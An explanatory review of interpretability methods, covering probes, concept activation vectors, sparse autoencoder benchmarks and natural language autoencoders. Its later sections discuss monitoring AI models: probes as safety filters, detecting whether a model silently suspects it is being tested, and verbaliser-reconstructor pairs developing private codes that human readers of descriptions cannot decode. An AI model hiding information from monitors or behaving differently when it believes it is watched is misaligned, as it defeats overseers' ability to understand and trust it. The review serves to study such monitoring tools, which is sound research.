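The probe with 1,000 hidden units was much better at memorising than the linear probe, but only 0.1 points better on the real tags. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, but probes on the second were more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe both to memorise and to predict the real tags.

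Selectivity may measure the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks for this reason. Its own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a warning, not proof that the property is absent. Barez and colleagues similarly interpret it as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe exploited.

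A control task should also preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when inserted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, so they were detecting more than position.

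### Whether the network uses the information

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose one unit in the bank's fraud network records the day of the week, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe could read the day perfectly from that unit, although the unit has no effect on any payment's score.

Something similar happens in real language models. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 74% of cases where a model had chosen the wrong one from about 50 candidates. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe scored 100% at every one of the 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text. But changing the activations along the related direction had by far the most localised effect, peaking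 at layer 5, so the probe's accuracy did not show where to intervene.

One way to test use is to erase the information and see whether the network gets worse at its job. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
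2. Remove the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and measure its accuracy at predicting words.
5. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

They also gave the network the correct labels for the missing property and retrained its last stage. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

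Elazar and colleagues trained a probe that could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet erasing this information changed BERT's accuracy at predicting words only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Accuracy was so high because the input included the word BERT was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, erasing phrase beginnings lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and erasing phrase endings lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little when the word is hidden. The researchers also found almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and its importance to BERT, but they tested only six properties, too few to say much about the general relationship.

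Erasure can also remove too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments with the original method and with newer ones. One of the newer methods, LEACE, provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use, and changes the activations much less than the original method does. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal, compared with 94.1% before.

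| Property | Original method | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations (41 types) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech (45 types) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad parts of speech (12 types) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage in two of the three cases. This is unsurprising, because for the detailed parts of speech the method removed 765 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. The LEACE results support the original conclusion that BERT uses these properties, but suggest that the effects are much smaller than they first seemed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable. Both methods target only information that a linear probe can read, so a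 network could still use the property in another form.

A probe can detect a property that affects a model's answers while giving most of its weight to parts of the activations that don't affect them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements incorrectly and studied a truth probe on its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into learned features, then ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%.

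The researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the answer, so a larger effect was to be expected. On statements they had not used to choose the features, the gap was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

### Network Dissection

To find out what a single unit detects, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched its responses to labelled regions of images. Their collection, Broden, has labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method works as follows:

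1. Run the network on every image and record how strongly the unit responds at each location.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
3. Enlarge the map of responses to the size of the image and mark every pixel above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both active and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are either. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
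5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a unit has 200 active pixels, people have labelled 300 pixels as "head", and 120 pixels are in both groups. The union is 200 + 300 − 120 = 380, so the IoU is 120/380, or about 0.32. This is eight times the threshold. (The method adds up the pixels across all the relevant images before dividing, so one good image is not enough.)

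The threshold is lenient. If the same unit shared only 20 pixels with "head", its IoU would be 20/480, or 0.042, and it would still count as a head detector even though 90% of its active pixels were elsewhere. But the threshold is too strict for very common concepts. Each unit is active on only 0.5% of pixels, so if grey covered 20% of them, a unit that responded only to grey would have an IoU of at most 0.005/0.2, or 0.025, which is too low to count as a grey detector. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

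Bau and colleagues checked the labels by asking people whether each one described the image patches that most activated its unit. They included only units that people had interpreted consistently. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Early layers mostly had detectors for colours and textures, while later layers had more detectors for objects and parts.

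One experiment mixed the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation, so that each new unit was a weighted combination of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, and the network gives the same outputs if the next layer reverses the rotation. But the number of different concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned many concepts with individual units, which was not inevitable. A low score for a layer's units is also poor evidence that the layer lacks a concept, because the concept may be spread across many units.

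Some units respond to several unrelated things. In GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responded to both white ellipsoids and jets, and another to both horses and dogs. Network Dissection keeps only the best label for each unit, so someone who reads "horse" would not expect the second unit to respond to a dog. Responding to dogs lowers the unit's IoU for "horse", but outlining horses inaccurately would too, so the score does not distinguish the two problems.

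The labels also depend on which concepts are in the collection. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a unit that detects something missing from Broden will score badly, even if its meaning is clear to a person. Even for concepts in the collection, the method's best match can differ from a person's description. People described one AlexNet unit as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered". More photographs of windows without panes, and of chequered objects that aren't windows, would help decide between the two descriptions.

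### Concept activation vectors

Because many concepts are spread across units, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looked for directions instead. The user defines a concept with examples. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras, the user collects photographs of striped things (as few as 30 in some of the paper's experiments) and a set of random photographs. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups using one layer's activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

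The next step, called TCAV, measures whether moving the activations in this direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". For a photograph *x*, the sensitivity is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

where *f*(*x*) is the layer's activations, *h* computes the zebra score from them, ∇*h* is the gradient and *v* is the CAV. In a layer with two units, a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 are positive, it is 0.8. The size of the sensitivity makes no difference, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra scores 1.

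Unlike a probe's accuracy, the TCAV score gives some evidence of whether the network uses a concept, because it depends on how the output responds. But even a meaningless set of photographs produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with different random photographs as counterexamples. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a different test, which compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

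Comparing a concept's score with the scores of random concepts is safer than testing it against 0.5. Suppose the gradient points in nearly the same direction for every zebra image. Most vectors will then score close to 0 or 1, including one built from a random set of photographs. Keeping that set and changing only the counterexamples might give a score of about 0.9 every time, so the random set would pass the test against 0.5. Scores from many other random sets would show that 0.9 is not unusual in this layer.

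CAVs can also vary between runs. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proved that a CAV's variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on image, tabular and text data and on models that combine images with text. But the TCAV score often stopped getting more stable as *N* grew, because it is the fraction of examples with positive sensitivities. If 60 of 100 zebras have clearly positive sensitivities and the other 40 have true sensitivities of zero, tiny errors in the CAV decide the signs of those 40, and the score can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of the average then falls in proportion to the number of runs.

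Averaging does not help if the examples define the wrong concept. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of "CEOs" and used it to sort photographs of stripes, pinstripes came first, perhaps because many of the CEOs wore suits. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement, where a vector labelled with one concept also represents another. In a skin-cancer application, they found that entanglement made the TCAV results impossible to interpret and that the choice of counterexamples could greatly change what a vector meant.

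Wenkmann and Garreau show that the vector for a concept can depend on where the concept appears in the image, and that vectors for the same concept in different layers need not have the same effect on the network. They recommend testing several layers, checking how much the vectors of related concepts overlap, and plotting where in the image each vector responds. They also cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which different sets of examples for the same concept produced vectors with little similarity.

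### Probes and directions in recent language models

Many recent studies train probes to find a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Such a probe might reveal when a model says something it represents as false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. This would happen if they detected whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. For arithmetic, probes could detect truth only in later layers,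 which fits the idea that the model has to compute the answer first.

The lesson for evaluation is that a test set drawn from the same source as the training examples can miss a complete failure. The size of the problem depends on what changes:

| What the probe detects | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of medical statements | Style or medical specialty | Largely unaffected |
| Truth of medical statements | Source of the statements | AUROC fell by 0.12 to 0.21 |
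| Language learners' proficiency | Source of the texts | Agreement with the true grades fell from 0.587 to 0.379 |
| Harmful requests | A later model built from the original | Similar AUROC |
| Harmful requests | Harmless prompts that sound harmful | 29% to 42% wrongly flagged |

The medical results come from *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), and those on learners from *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). The learner study suggests that its probes had relied on clues such as language and topic. On new sources, they were only 0.043 better than the study's baseline. The last two rows come from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). Its probes kept working on later models even though the direction for harmful requests had rotated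 by up to 35°. The false alarms are more worrying if such a probe is to be used as a safety filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also perform poorly on long inputs and conversations of several turns.

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations still contain the information it was trained to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Probes trained on one dataset often failed on another because the relationship between the activations and correctness had changed. New probes trained on the second dataset could still work well.

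Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, distinguish two causes of such failures. If most of the harmful requests in the training data use role-play, a probe may learn to detect role-play. Or the model may represent harm differently in role-play and in direct requests. More varied training data can fix the first problem, but in the second case no single direction is right for both contexts. Their method learns one direction that all contexts share, plus a correction for each context. It detected concepts more accurately than single directions when the link between concept and context changed, and the shared direction also worked in contexts absent from the training data.

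Researchers often test whether a direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations, a method called steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that steering has turned out less reliable than early results suggested. A common way to find a direction is to take pairs of examples with and without the behaviour and average the differences between their activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering with this average works better when the individual differences point the same way. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which matches neither difference.

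Probe accuracy can also be a better guide to steering success in some models than in others. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions for relations between broader and narrower concepts could be read from four models and used to control their word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the relations were often reasonably easy to read, but changing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected its word predictions.

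## Whether learned features and written descriptions of activations are correct

A probe or a concept activation vector can only find a property that a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders start from the activations themselves. The first split each activation into learned features, and the second describe it in a few short paragraphs. Nobody knows the right features or the right description for a real language model, so researchers judge both tools largely by how well they can rebuild the original activation from the features or the description. But a tool can rebuild an activation quite accurately from the wrong features or from false sentences.

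### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Each feature is a direction, and only a few are active at once. For an activation *x*, an encoder computes a strength *z* for each feature, which is zero for most of them. A decoder then multiplies each feature's direction *d* by its strength and adds up the results:

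*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

where *b* is a learned constant. The standard training objective, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give it in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*ₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. The autoencoder usually has far more features than the activation has dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

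Suppose an activation is (3, 4), and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. But an autoencoder that never learned (0.6, 0.8) would still rebuild the activation exactly from the other two directions, so the missing feature would not increase its reconstruction error.

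The objective also doesn't specify what each feature means, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate the feature and write a label.

### Scores that stand in for the true features

The most common score is explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

where *x̄* is the average activation. This is R², the measure used for proxy models, applied to activations instead of outputs.

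Automated scoring tests the labels. In Korznikov's version, a language model reads up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". Another copy of the model is given only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. The score is the share of correct guesses, so 0.5 is chance. A label can score well by describing something that often appears alongside what actually activates the feature. If a feature responds to the names of months, and most of the test passages that mention months are news reports, the label "news reports" will score well too. The OpenAI researchers who first automated this kind of scoring warned that such labels may fail when the data change, and Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat the warning in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify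 Without Explaining*.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features capture a known concept, such as positive sentiment. The researcher picks the features, often just one, whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, and trains a linear probe on those features.

RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. The researcher takes the activation for "Paris", replaces some of its feature strengths with those from "Tokyo", and lets the model continue. After a good edit, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

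### Recovery of known features

Researchers can check learned features directly if they generate the activations themselves, because they then know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each artificial activation by combining about 20 of them. To make the data more realistic, they varied how often each true feature occurred, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. They then trained four popular autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 features and the correct average number of active ones.

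TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders all explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This helps explain the high reconstruction scores, because a feature that occurs once in 300,000 activations contributes almost nothing to the variance.

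Rarity is only part of the explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, with an explained variance of about 0.67. They attribute the difference to TopK's stricter rule, which allows the same number of active features for every activation. BatchTopK fixes only the total for a batch, which leaves more room for solutions that reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions.

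These percentages probably do not carry over to real models. The artificial features occur independently, which Korznikov and colleagues say makes the task easier than the real one. However, the artificial activations are more crowded, with about 20 active features sharing 100 dimensions, compared with about 160 sharing 2,304 in a typical experiment on Gemma. An explained variance of about 0.7 is compatible with finding nearly all of the features or almost none, and that result does carry over.

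### Partly random autoencoders

To find out how much the scores on real activations depend on learning, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with some parts held at random values:

- With a frozen decoder, the features' directions are random and never change. Training only affects when each feature is active.
- With a frozen encoder, the pattern that each feature responds to is random. Training only affects the features' thresholds and directions.
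- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at a random value, and its cosine similarity with that value must stay at 0.8 or above, where 1 means that the directions are identical.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
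| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated scoring, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines "match" trained autoencoders, citing 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. This is a little generous to the baselines, because it uses the best one for each measure. They also ran 30 comparisons per measure across several layers and models. The fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for RAVEL. Training helps, but much less than one would expect if these scores measured whether an autoencoder had found real features.

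The probing result occurs because the test picks the best match from 73,728 features, and among that many, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is not entirely random, because it can still capture part of a real feature. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature. But when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a real feature, the probing score was still 0.64 and the RAVEL score 0.68. These scores are stronger evidence for their conclusion than the original baseline.

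Their argument about TopK is weaker. Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the trained version on real activations, and from this they infer that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. But if these scores cannot show whether an autoencoder has found real features, as they argue, then the scores cannot show that TopK failed to find them.

RAVEL may also be uninformative in some layers. In a later layer of Gemma, the trained autoencoder scored 0.51 and the baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit with no effect would score about the same.

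Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend comparing any new design with the same partly random baselines, and say that a large advantage over them would be better evidence of genuine learning.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

Most researchers compare sparse autoencoders with SAEBench, a collection of tests that includes the ones above. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its measures. Besides automated scoring, RAVEL and sparse probing, they were:

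- sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its probes more carefully.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which trains a probe on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then deletes the features that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.

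Chanin assessed the measures in three ways, one of which was how noisy they are. For this, Chanin ran every test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The last column below gives the smallest difference between two autoencoders, with one run each, that a researcher can be 95% confident is not noise.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
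|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated scoring | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

By this standard, a single run could not have established Korznikov's difference of 0.03 on sparse probing, which is one reason to repeat such comparisons. The equally small difference on automated scoring is more likely to be real, although the two studies tested different autoencoders.

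Another test of a measure is whether it can tell autoencoders apart and whether its scores improve as they train. When Chanin deleted 500 features, SCR and TPP scores fell as the autoencoders trained longer. At SCR's usual setting of 10 features, its scores still fell for two of the four autoencoders. Chanin also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the others were RAVEL and two settings of sae-probes. On several of the remaining scores, a different variant won in each of the three training runs, so if a researcher tested each variant only once, the result would depend mostly on the random seed.

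For the final test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, and correlated each measure with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing did fairly well, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the autoencoders could be expected to represent. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at its usual setting. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even at SCR's usual setting, a perfect autoencoder built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable measure. Automated scoring and RAVEL could not be tested this way because they need real language.

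A measure can rank autoencoders in roughly the right order and still give high scores to bad ones, so Chanin's support for probing need not conflict with the high probing scores of Korznikov's random baselines. In Chanin's data, probing with 16 features was more than 99% accurate on single features for almost every autoencoder, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

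Researchers can also check whether the same features reappear when they retrain the autoencoder. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with others trained on much less. Autoencoders trained on five million tokens often did nearly as well on reconstruction and sparse probing. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of their features closely matched a feature of the full-data autoencoder. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. That 29% may be close to the highest match one can expect, since Chanin cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features. A researcher who finds an interesting feature should therefore check that it reappears in another run before treating it as part of the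 model.

### Natural language autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder's features still need labels, and a list of labels can be hard to interpret. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the list of features with ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model they want to study:

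1. The verbaliser receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from its errors by ordinary regression.

Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers begin with a "warm start". They show Claude Opus 4.5 the text that led to each activation, ask it to guess which features a language model would use to predict the next word, and train both copies on the guesses. The NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the warm start, and 60% to 80% by the end of reinforcement learning. A penalty also keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its style after the warm start. This matters because, as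 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say, the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to what the activation means.

They tested the descriptions on five tasks for which they knew what information the activation should contain. Performance on all five improved with training, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on a classification task rose from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on every task, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing NLAs with each other.

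The researchers also tested whether the verbaliser used a hidden code, passing information through its choice or order of words. If it did, rewording the description should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the description, shuffling its points and translating it into French all had only small effects.

The descriptions contained many false claims about the text, and training did not make them rarer. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about general themes were right, compared with 24% of claims about specific details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA generated the name of a source that was not in the passage. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes that recur at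 several points in the text and to confirm them by other methods.

Some of the researchers' own confirmations used interventions. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and let it write the second. The NLA's description suggested that the second line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and about half the time it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the activation influenced the rhyme, even though the edit did not always produce the new one.

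Descriptions of what a model suspects are harder to confirm. To measure whether Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, the researchers used the NLA to describe activations at 50 random points in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description indicated suspicion. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted, and both were about designing evaluations. The share of transcripts counted also fell or stayed level when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that activations recording only a prompt's artificial style would produce the same pattern. The results therefore show that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use, but leave open whether that difference is a suspicion of being tested.

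NLAs also take about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every activation in a long transcript is impractical. Because the verbaliser is itself a language model, it may infer things that were never in the activation.

### A warm start made of false statements

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that tested how much an NLA's accuracy depends on its warm start. The experimenters trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They warm-started one on Claude's normal guesses and the other on statements Claude had been told to write that were related to the text but false. For example, Claude wrote that the craft in an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art came from Portuguese fishing villages. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of each NLA's claims were true of the text.

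| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false statements ended up reconstructing nearly as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reconstruction quality therefore barely reflected a tenfold difference in accuracy. In the normal NLA, reinforcement learning improved reconstruction but made the claims less accurate.

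The 99.3% figure should be compared with 92.4% for the normal NLA, which was also very inaccurate. Both NLAs used a small model and a fifth of the training documents in Anthropic's recipe for that model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 makes claims that are far more accurate, even though it explains less of the variance, about 61%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using reconstruction to measure whether descriptions are true, but weak evidence about how often the best NLAs are wrong.

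One likely reason for the result is that Claude usually quoted the text's last word correctly even when the rest of its answer was false. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each normal guess, which deals with that last word, explained 67% of the variance. The false statements may also have been wrong in consistent ways that the reconstructor could learn to correct.

In a related test, the experimenters added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to each of Claude's guesses. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Because the sentence never changed, it took up space and gave no information about the activation. Training evidently removes text that is useless to the reconstructor, but a false statement can be very useful if it varies with the activation.

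Denamganaï proves a general version of this point. If someone swaps the words "dog" and "bread" in every description, then swaps them back before the text reaches the reconstructor, the reconstructions and every score based on them stay the same. But a person who reads the swapped descriptions will be wrong about every passage on dogs or bread, so no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will understand the descriptions correctly.

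Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, looked for such conventions using artificial data with known contents. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor still relied on, as though "blue" had come to mean "large". With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a useful way to separate a description's plain English meaning from information that only the original reconstructor can decode. Denamganaï made a similar swap on two released NLAs and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma-3-12B, but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

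Dingeto also replaced individual claims in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a specific claim noticeably affected reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the score stayed high after paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the text's general subject.

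### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if NLAs made no mistakes about the text. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. In their example, an NLA writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not change the score. Intervening on the activation could distinguish these descriptions, because they imply different changes in the model's behaviour.

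One could object that the words must describe what the activation does, because editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that the researchers learned what this activation does by watching the model's output, not from the reconstruction score. This seems right, but it limits the criticism, because researchers can use an NLA to suggest an explanation and then test it by intervention, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. The criticism is most serious when no such test is available, which Šekrst and Geld point out is often the case for the hidden motives and suspicions that people most want NLAs to reveal.

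Denamganaï directly tested the difference between identifying and describing, using conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two claims changed. Monitors then tried to pick out the true account using the activation, the NLA's description or the full transcript. Denamganaï scored each monitor by its gain, the fraction of the gap between its score with shuffled evidence and a perfect score that it closes when given the real evidence. If a monitor scores 0.40 with shuffled evidence and 0.47 with the real evidence, its gain is 0.07/0.60, or about 12%.

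Monitors could usually tell which conversation a description came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They were much worse at telling the true account from the false versions. A language model that read the descriptions had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. The problem also occurred with a tool other than NLAs, a model trained to answer questions about activations, where the gain was only 19%.

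These comparisons concern facts that anyone could check in the transcript. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript does not settle. Denamganaï determined this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect whether the hint had caused the answer from the activations of both models, but the NLAs' descriptions never mentioned the hint.

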